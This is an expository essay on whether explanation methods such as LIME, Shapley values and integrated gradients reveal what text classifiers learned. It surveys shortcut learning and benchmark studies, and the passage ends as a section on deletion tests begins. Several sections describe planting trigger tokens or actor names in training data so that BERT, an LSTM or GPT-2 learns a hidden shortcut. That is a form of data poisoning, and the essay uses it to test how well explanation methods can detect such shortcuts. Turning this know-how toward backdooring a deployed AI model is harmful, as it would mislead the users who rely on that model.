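# Whether explanations of single predictions reveal what a text classifier has learned

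## Text classifiers and the explanation of single predictions

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews, usually with a probability for each class. It takes the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns from texts that people have labelled. Developers mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out texts, which are labelled texts from the same collection that they did not use for training. Accuracy does not show how the classifier arrives at its answers, so researchers have built methods that explain one prediction at a time. An explanation is usually a list of words from the text, each with an attribution score, a number for the word's contribution to the predicted class. A person, or more recently a program, then judges whether those words are good reasons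 for the prediction.

The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The classifier labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either class. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class.

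A rule of this kind is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change. The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups and carried the same headers, so the shortcut worked on them too. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages for each class from outside the newsgroups. The classifier labeled 57.3% of these pages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A second classifier, which they trained after removing many of the misleading features by hand, did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Removing only the headers would not have been enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

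The explanation only raised a suspicion, which the word counts and the outside web pages confirmed. Even the cleaned classifier lost almost twenty points on the web pages, so the header words cannot account for the whole drop. A developer often has no outside test set and must then rely on the explanation alone. Whether the explanation is sufficient depends first on what its scores measure.

### How the methods score words

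The simplest method is omission: delete a word and see what happens. If p(c | x) is the probability of class c for the text x, then

score(w) = p(c | x) − p(c | x without w)

and a positive score means that the word raised the probability. An early version, in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), measured how far a network's internal representation of a sentence moves when one word is missing. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied omission to sentences from film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label. Because they used the correct label and not the predicted one, a strongly negative score marks a word that misled the network. "Skip" got −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a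 sentence with a positive label.

Omission can miss words that the classifier relies on. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and either is enough to determine the prediction, deleting one of them leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes many words at once, many times over. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default procedure. For a text with n distinct words, the program draws a number s between 1 and n at random, picks s words at random and deletes every copy of them. It does this 5,000 times and queries the classifier for a probability on each damaged text. Each damaged text receives a weight that falls as more words go missing:

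weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/n))² / (2ν²) )

Here ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. The program then fits a linear model

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ

in which zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not. It chooses the coefficients that make the weighted squared differences between g and the classifier's probabilities as small as possible, with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient βᵢ is the score of word i, and the user normally sees only the few words with the largest ones.

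Despite the "local" in its name, LIME gives scores that describe the classifier's behaviour over a wide neighbourhood of texts with words removed. By the formula, a text that has lost half its words still has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost 90% of them has a weight of 0.02. The average sample has lost about half. The bandwidth determines how wide the neighbourhood is, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose it. In one of their experiments, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so whether the word counted for or against the class depended on a setting that few users change.

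The theory is more reassuring for simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a linear classifier, the LIME score of a word is approximately the classifier's coefficient for that word times the word's value in the text. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had earlier found much the same for a version of LIME for tabular data, but warned that poorly chosen parameters can make it miss important features.

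Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a text classifier the words are the players and the output is the payoff. Start from an empty text, add the words one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value of word i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

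The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets of words, which is more than a million for a text of twenty words, so programs estimate the sum from samples.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for these values. They considered additive explanations, which consist of a starting value plus a score for each word, and required three properties. The starting value and scores must add up to the classifier's output. An absent word must get a score of zero. A word's score must not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other words. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. They also showed that a weighted linear regression like LIME's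 returns exactly these values if it gives the most weight to texts with nearly all or nearly none of their words, though it generally does not return them with LIME's usual weights.

The starting value is also a choice. *The Explanation Game* (2019) suggests using the model's average output or its output for a neutral input, such as an empty string in sentiment classification.

### A classifier on which the methods agree

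Take a review classifier and two words, "slow" and "superb", with these probabilities for the class "positive":

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "slow" only | 0.2 |
| "superb" only | 0.9 |
| both | 0.6 |

The text to explain contains both words and has a probability of 0.6. Omission subtracts the probability after each deletion from 0.6. Without "slow" the probability is 0.9, so "slow" scores 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Without "superb" it is 0.2, so "superb" scores 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding "slow" takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 if it is added first and from 0.9 to 0.6 if it is added second, a change of −0.3 both times. Adding "superb" raises the probability by 0.4 in either order. LIME fits the best linear model, and 0.5 − 0.3z₁ + 0.4z₂ reproduces all four probabilities exactly.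 With the penalty on large coefficients set to zero, its scores are again −0.3 and +0.4.

The methods agree because this classifier is additive, meaning that each word has the same effect whatever else is in the text. There is therefore no interaction between words, which is the difference between the joint effect of two words and the sum of their separate effects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identified this independence as an assumption behind every explanation that colours words by importance.

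Additivity also depends on the scale. Many methods work with the raw score that a classifier computes before turning it into a probability. For two classes, this score usually amounts to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, "slow" changes the output by −1.39 when it is alone and by −1.79 when it appears with "superb". The two words therefore interact on this scale, although the four probabilities are unchanged, and omission and Shapley values no longer agree.

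### Methods that look inside the classifier

Omission, LIME and Shapley values need only the classifier's outputs. For neural networks there are cheaper methods that use the network's internals. A network of this kind turns each token into a word embedding, a vector that represents the word, placed so that related words lie close together. The gradient of the output with respect to that vector measures how fast the output changes when the embedding shifts by a tiny amount. A gradient has as many components as the embedding, often hundreds, and someone has to decide how to turn them into one number per word. One option is the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative and so cannot separate words that speak for the class from words that speak against it. Another is gradient times input, the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

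score(i) = ∇ᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and f is the output for the class. This score has a sign.

Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave an example with a single input: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although x is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input:

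IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The formula scores each component of a word's embedding, and the word's score is the sum of these. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an embedding of zeros as the baseline. No word has that embedding, so the points along the line don't correspond to any possible text.

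Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, adapted it to text. The network's raw score for a class is the relevance to distribute. Each unit in a layer passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

R(j ← k) = R(k) × z(j,k) / Σ z(j′,k)

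Here z(j,k) is the contribution of unit j to unit k, and the sum runs over all the units that feed k. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and at the input layer the relevances of a word's embedding components add up to the word's score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives an example from the same newsgroup collection, a post that a network had correctly assigned to the medical group. The method scored "sickness", "body" and "discomfort" as evidence for medicine and "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against it. The squared gradient also picked out the medical words but could not show which words counted for the class and which counted against it.

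Even without any interaction, a method can give scores other than −0.3 and +0.4 for the review classifier in the table. If a one-layer network computes 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4, with 0.5 as its constant term, the propagation rule that Arras and colleagues used shares the constant equally between the two inputs. "Slow" then scores −0.05 and "superb" +0.65 (apart from a very small correction that keeps the division stable), because the method distributes the whole 0.6 rather than the change from 0.5. Neither pair of numbers is a mistake, but someone who reads −0.05 will conclude that "slow" hardly mattered.

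Attribution methods disagree more when words interact. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley approach splits it equally. The researchers thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) concluded that every attribution method makes assumptions about what it means for a word to be absent, what to compare the text with, or how to distribute credit through the network. That seems right, and it means that a word's contribution has no single value independent of those assumptions. This need not matter much for debugging if the method ranks the right words highest, but on real networks even that is uncertain.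 In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four methods on one film-review sentence and one network, BERT. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from gradient length, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Someone who looks at four such lists will tend to prefer the one that makes the most sense, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. They distinguished faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier actually used, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. An explanation can have either without the other. A program that has learned to imitate human explanations will produce plausible text that may have nothing to do with the classifier. The list in the newsgroup case was faithful but implausible.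 "Posting" and "Host" are implausible reasons for calling a post atheist, and the list was valuable because it included them, exposing a fault that a method that tended to favour sensible-looking words would have hidden.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the classifier worked would not need one. Testing whether explanations make people better at their task does not measure faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected what the classifier did. The example is contrived, but the same problem affects any method whose output happens to look better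 on easy texts.

Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may differ between tasks, classifiers and kinds of input, rather than concluding that explanations are useless. This is sensible, but it makes explanations harder to use, because the user needs to know how faithful a method is for the classifier and text at hand.

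### Four premises

In practice, people draw conclusions about classifiers from lists of words, sometimes successfully. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers with no background in machine learning ten explanations of the newsgroup classifier's predictions, each listing ten words, and asked them to mark words the classifier should ignore. They retrained the classifier without those words and repeated the exercise twice with new workers. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose, although the workers did not know about those pages.

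Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, made the inference explicit when they set out to automate it. They assumed that LIME's explanations are faithful, and they counted a correct prediction as trustworthy if its explanation is plausible. To get from there to a verdict on the classifier takes four premises:

1. The listed words are the ones that the classifier used.
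2. Their scores reflect how the classifier used them in context.
3. The words bear on the class.
4. What holds for this prediction holds more widely.

The opposite conclusion, that a classifier relies on a shortcut, needs the same support, except that the words must be irrelevant to the class. Readers can wrongly conclude that a classifier relies on a shortcut, just as they can wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

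Each premise can fail on its own. Bastings and colleagues cited earlier findings that when a film review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of the review. An explanation that scored every other word correctly but left out the rating would miss what decided the prediction. How often this happens depends on the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues built classifiers that used at most ten words for any text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. We cannot be as certain which words a neural network uses, so Bastings and colleagues trained theirs on data with planted shortcuts, artificial tokens that decide the label. They found that some popular methods often failed to rank those tokens highest.

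An explanation can also identify the right words but give them misleading scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains both "not" and "funny" and 0 otherwise. This is the product of two inputs, a case that Sarpong and Commey worked through. With an empty text as the starting point, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each word ½. A second classifier that adds ½ for each of the two words would receive the same explanation. But removing "not" lowers the first classifier's output to 0 and the second's only to ½. The explanation identifies the words both classifiers used but doesn't show that the first responds only to the combination.

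In the newsgroup case, the words do not bear on the class. All the evidence indicates that the classifier did use "Posting", so the explanation correctly listed it, and the fault lay in what the classifier had learned. Recognising that fault requires knowing what the words mean. A person already has this knowledge, and an automated relevance check, such as the one Cho and colleagues built, tries to supply it by measuring how closely each word is related to the name of the class.

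An explanation of a single prediction can miss words that the classifier relies on elsewhere, because each of these methods scores only the words in the text at hand. "Posting" was absent from 78% of the training texts, so an explanation for any of those could not have listed it, however faithful the method. Someone who checked only one of them might have seen nothing but religious vocabulary and been satisfied. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that explaining a single prediction is not enough to establish trust in a model. They proposed choosing a small set of texts whose explanations together cover the words that matter most across the collection, which leaves open how many texts are enough and who chooses them.

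## Testing explanations with planted words

The first premise, that the listed words are the ones the classifier used, is hard to check because nobody knows which words a neural network used. Researchers have therefore compared explanations with various substitutes for the right answer, such as the words that human annotators mark as relevant. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example of how comparison with human annotation can mislead. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the 20 Newsgroups collection, 11 of them in posts to the electronics group, so a classifier has probably learned to treat it as a sign of electronics. An explanation method marked the name as relevant but the human annotator did not, so scoring the method against the annotator would have penalised it for what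 was probably a correct answer.

Other stand-ins include the change in the classifier's output when words are deleted, which the next section covers. Bastings and colleagues noted that these stand-ins had led to conflicting recommendations about which method to use. They planted shortcuts to supply the right answer directly.

### The protocol

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that an explanation method ought to find.
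2. Add texts containing the shortcut to a real dataset, and build a separate test set in which every text contains it.
3. Train two classifiers of the same design, one on the original data and one on the mixture.
4. Verify that the classifier trained on the mixture relies on the shortcut.
5. Use each explanation method to rank the tokens of the test texts.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

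Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut. In the single-token type, #0 anywhere in the text means class 0 and #1 means class 1. In the token-in-context type, #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair type, every text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label. The last two types imitate shortcuts such as film ratings, where "3" on its own means little but "3 out of 10" shows that the review is negative.

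To make each synthetic text, the researchers drew a text at random from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and assigned the label that the shortcut prescribed, regardless of the text's content. An enthusiastic review containing #0 could become a negative example. The synthetic texts made each dataset 20% larger, so about one training text in six contained a complete shortcut. For the two-token types, the researchers also inserted a single token into some of the original texts without changing their labels, so that the presence of a strange token would not be enough to predict the label.

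The verification consists of two tests. The classifier trained on the mixture should label close to 100% of the synthetic test texts correctly, which means that it has learned the shortcut and applies it consistently. Every such classifier scored at least 99.7%. The classifier trained on the original data should label about 50% of the same texts correctly, which means that nothing else in them predicts the label. These classifiers all scored 50%. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the shortcut types.

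For the two-token types, this verification cannot show whether the classifier uses both tokens. Every synthetic test text contains the complete pattern, so a classifier that responded to #1 alone and ignored the context token would pass both tests. The lone tokens in the training data discourage this behaviour but may not prevent it. If it did occur, an explanation that listed only #1 would be correct but would still lose half its marks.

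Bastings and colleagues scored the rankings in two ways. Precision at k is the share of planted tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens, averaged over the test texts:

precision@k = (1/|D|) Σ |topₖ(x) ∩ planted(x)| / k

D is the set of test texts, and k is the number of planted tokens, which is 1 or 2. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to see all the planted tokens. A perfect method has a mean rank of 1 for single tokens and 2 for the two-token types. If a method ranks the token #1 first and the context token 40th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 40. Together, the two measures distinguish a near miss from a token ranked far down the list.

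### Results on BERT and an LSTM

The experiments used three English datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Bastings and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each: an LSTM, which reads a text in sequence and carries a memory from word to word, and BERT, a larger network that others had already trained on a great deal of text. The table gives precision for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair types, in that order. The integrated gradients results are for the version that starts from the raw class score and uses a placeholder symbol as the baseline. The LIME results are for the version that uses 3,000 samples and replaces words with the symbol for an unknown word.

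| Network and method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
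| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

How the methods rank depends on the network. On BERT, the length (or norm) of the gradient vector found almost every planted token, with precision between 0.87 and 1.0, while the precision of gradient times input never exceeded 0.59. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every token, while gradient length found only about half of the tokens in the two-token types. Bastings and colleagues suspected that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, but they did not test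 this.

Methods that found a simple shortcut did not always find a slightly harder one either. On the LSTM trained on IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.0 for single tokens to 0.35 for tokens in context. Its mean rank for tokens in context was 212, worse than the 161 expected from a random ordering. A method can do worse than chance if it scores one of the two tokens as evidence against the class, which pushes that token towards the bottom of the ranking. LIME almost always found single tokens on both networks, but on BERT it found only 0.59 of the token-in-context words in the toxicity data, with a mean rank of 77. A user who saw LIME's top ten words would often have seen only one of the rule's two tokens.

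Small choices in how to run a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered precision from nearly 1.0 to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Integrated gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input when the baseline was embeddings of zeros, but using a mask symbol as the baseline raised its precision for single tokens on IMDB from 0.59 to 0.99. LIME's precision for single tokens in the toxicity data rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 1.0 with 3,000. Knowing only that a developer used LIME or integrated gradients is therefore little help in judging how far to trust the list.

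All these numbers come from a single training run per classifier, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The gap between 0.99 and 0.29 for single tokens on BERT is too large to dismiss as noise, and it is relevant to the film-review sentence in which four methods disagreed about "eastwood". Gradient length best recovered the planted tokens on BERT, and it also ranked "eastwood" highest there. This gives some reason to suspect that the token affected the prediction, but gradient length does not show in which direction.

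### Joined texts and the missing sign

Scoring tokens by vector length, which has no sign, is at most a small disadvantage in the planted-token test. The planted token outweighs everything else in the text, so a method loses almost nothing if it cannot separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. Bastings and colleagues also ranked signed scores with evidence for the predicted class first, so a signed method could do worse by giving a planted token a strongly negative score. Methods that use vector length avoid this problem because a length is never negative.

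Poerner and colleagues had used a test in which the sign of a word's score matters more. They shuffled the sentences of held-out texts, joined them ten at a time and had a classifier label the result. A method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest for the predicted class came from a text of that class. They ran the test on newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews, with five networks for each, all older designs than BERT. On Yelp, gradient length had a hit rate of 0.61 to 0.70, no better than picking a word at random (0.66 to 0.70). On the newsgroup posts it beat chance, but its hit rate was only 0.25 to 0.47 on the four recurrent networks, which read text in sequence as the LSTM does. Layer-wise relevance propagation reached 0.79 to 0.85 on the same networks. Poerner and colleagues attributed gradient length's poor results to its lack of a sign, which is plausible because a joined text contains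 strong evidence for several classes. But they did not test BERT, so the difference between the networks may account for part of the contrast with the planted-token results.

Gradient length doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted probability, but a developer can usually find out by deleting the word and checking how the probability changes. This may not work if another word in the text has the same effect on the prediction.

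The advantage of joined texts is that the classifier responds to ordinary language and to whatever it has really learned. But the researchers know only which sentences the evidence should come from, not which words, so a method is marked correct even if it picks "the" from the right sentence. The expected answer can also be wrong, because a positive review may contain a negative sentence. Poerner and colleagues therefore trusted the comparison between methods more than the absolute scores.

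Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, refined the idea and applied it to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They joined two or four texts, half of them from the class to be explained, and used only texts that the classifier labelled correctly when given each one separately. Their score is the share of total attribution that is positive in texts of that class or negative in the others. Explanations of a classifier with random weights scored about 0.51. Across the three datasets, integrated gradients scored 0.83 to 0.94 and LIME 0.85 to 0.90, while the other four methods scored near 0.5.

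One of those four was the gradient, which seems to contradict the results on BERT. But Mariotti and colleagues averaged the components of the gradient vector, and Bastings and colleagues had also found that version to be poor. The vector's length could not have been credited for negative evidence under this score, because a length is never negative. The two studies agree about LIME, which did well on both tests. They differ about integrated gradients, where the choice of baseline mattered a great deal for BERT in the planted-token test but much less on the joined texts. There, the method did quite well with every baseline that Mariotti and colleagues tried.

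Grammar can also supply a known answer. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because "link" is singular. Poerner and colleagues trained networks to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural and checked whether each method ranked the subject highest when the prediction was correct. Relevance propagation did so in 86% to 91% of cases. A variant of LIME that samples strings of at most six words had been among the best methods on the joined texts, but here it ranked the subject highest in only 62% to 67% of cases, about as good as always choosing the word just before the verb. Short samples often contain the words near the verb but not its subject, so the variant could not detect the connection between the two. A ranking of methods on one task may therefore not hold on another.

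### When the data supply the answer

A dataset can also fix which words are informative without any strange tokens. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt", for example. The classifier has to identify the version. In one dataset they changed only the words that refer to the grammatical subject, and in the other they changed every gendered word. Because the rest of the sentence is the same in all three versions, only the changed words are associated with the label. The score for an explanation is

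mass accuracy = Σ sⱼhⱼ

where sⱼ is the attribution score of word j, rescaled so that the scores in a sentence are positive and add up to 1, and hⱼ is 1 for a changed word and 0 for any other. A method that puts 90% of its attribution on one changed word and nothing on another still gets 0.9. Wilming and colleagues wanted this leniency because a classifier may need only one of the informative words.

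Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT that Wilming and colleagues trained. But most methods scored below 0.25 on the dataset in which only the subject words changed, so more than three quarters of their attribution fell on words that carried no information about the label. Scores improved when the researchers also trained BERT's word embeddings for the task, and most methods scored higher still on a small network trained on no other text. The researchers concluded that gender associations from BERT's earlier training distort the explanations.

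The scores can be read another way, because the known answer here comes from the data and not from the classifier. BERT was trained on many texts in which a name like "Bella" belongs to a woman. If it uses that name as a clue, an explanation that highlights "Bella" is faithful, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. Retraining the embeddings may have improved the explanations, or it may have made the classifier rely on the right words, and mass accuracy cannot distinguish between the two. Wilming and colleagues chose this standard deliberately, because they consider it misleading to discuss the features a model "used" without reference to the data. It is the wrong standard for someone debugging a classifier, who wants to find words that sway the classifier even though they carry no information about the label.

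### Rarer shortcuts and newer models

One objection to planted tokens is that they are too artificial. The token #1 never occurs in ordinary text, has no meaning of its own and always indicates the correct label. Real shortcuts can come close to this, as "Posting" did in the newsgroups, but many will be rarer and less reliable.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews, so that one name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a language model that generates text, to output a label for each review. When about 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, replacing the original name in positive test reviews with the one planted in negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. The reverse substitution in negative test reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the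 training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier mislabelled every test review containing the name associated with the opposite class. Even a name in 0.1% of the reviews, with only 80% of those in the expected class, lowered accuracy by four points. A classifier can therefore learn a rare and imperfectly consistent shortcut, and needs far less than the 20% of added data in the earlier protocol to do so.

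Eshuijs and colleagues then compared LIME, integrated gradients and their own method, which uses attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. They inserted either the "bad" actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and measured how well the size of the attribution score separated the two. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut name scores higher than a randomly chosen other name. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and the new method did about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. The new method separated the two groups of scores by a wider margin and needed one pass through the network, while LIME needed 3,000. The comparison favored the new method, because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these names.

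This comparison does not show how easily a user would notice the shortcut, because a name can consistently score higher than other names and still rank too low to appear in the list of ten words. Eshuijs and colleagues also did not test gradient length, the most successful method on BERT, so it is unclear whether that method works on this kind of model.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by 2026 standards. Work on larger models often relies on measures that don't require a known answer. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares attribution methods on six language models, but scores them mainly by how the output changes when tokens are removed or kept. The precision figures for BERT and the LSTM should not be applied to current models. There is little reason to expect the ranking to hold for another design, given how much it changed between those two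 networks.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) looked for inserted words inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features out of many. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the autoencoder's 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then scored each feature with SHAP, a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values.

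Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they would know the correct answers. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word, then tested whether SHAP gave high scores to the features that the edit had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 for added sentiment but 0.52, near chance, for deleted sentiment. Most of the deletions did affect GPT-2's output. In 77% of the pairs, the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" moved in the expected direction. They suggested that a deletion shifts many features slightly, each by too little to detect.

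They also tested whether several methods agree, a check that a developer without known answers might try. On the nonlinear version of the small classifier, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when the researchers intervened on the features and measured the effect on GPT-2's output, the scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.28 at most, and not reliably with its direction. Some of this mismatch may not be due to errors in SHAP, because the scores explained the small classifier while the effects were measured on GPT-2. Still, methods that share assumptions can share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

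### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in all these tests knew what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this difference in image classifiers, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the planted signal if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched.

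They also explained the predictions of normal classifiers on images that contained the signal, a check missing from the planted-token results. For dog photographs with a tag, they scored each explanation by its similarity to one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Four gradient-based methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it did not, so they highlighted the tag almost regardless of whether it mattered. The precision figures of Bastings and colleagues cover only classifiers that rely on the planted tokens, so a method that favoured odd-looking tokens would have scored well. Bastings and colleagues could have run a similar check, because they had also trained classifiers on only the original data.

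Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating without an explanation was 4. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned. The median was below 3 only for people who had been warned and who saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut itself.

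Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the shortcut. That is a little harsh on SmoothGrad, since users who had not been warned gave normal classifiers a median rating of 4 and faulty ones a 3. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies by proposing a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some methods may be effective.

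Shortcuts may be easier to spot in text than in images, because an explanation can list the words that influenced a prediction. A reader who finds "Posting" among the reasons for an "atheism" label will be puzzled without any warning. An actor's name in a film review is less conspicuous, since the reader may think it reasonable that good actors make good films. Some shortcuts, such as the amount of overlap between two sentences, have no word to highlight. They are closer to the blurred backgrounds, which the image methods struggled to reveal even when the researchers knew about them. Bastings and colleagues restricted their protocol to shortcuts made of words for this reason. Developers who already have a kind of shortcut in mind can use the protocol to choose an explanation method for it, by planting a similar shortcut in their data and retraining the classifier.

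## Testing explanations by deleting words

A planted-word test requires retraining the classifier, and it covers only the kind of shortcut the researchers planted. Deletion tests avoid both limits. If the words an explanation ranks highest were responsible for the prediction, deleting them should weaken it. A developer can check this on any classifier and any text without knowing beforehand which words the classifier relies on.

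The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the whole text x, and let r be the words that the explanation lists. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the predicted probability falls sharply when the listed words are deleted. Sufficiency, for which lower scores are better, is low if the listed words alone give nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

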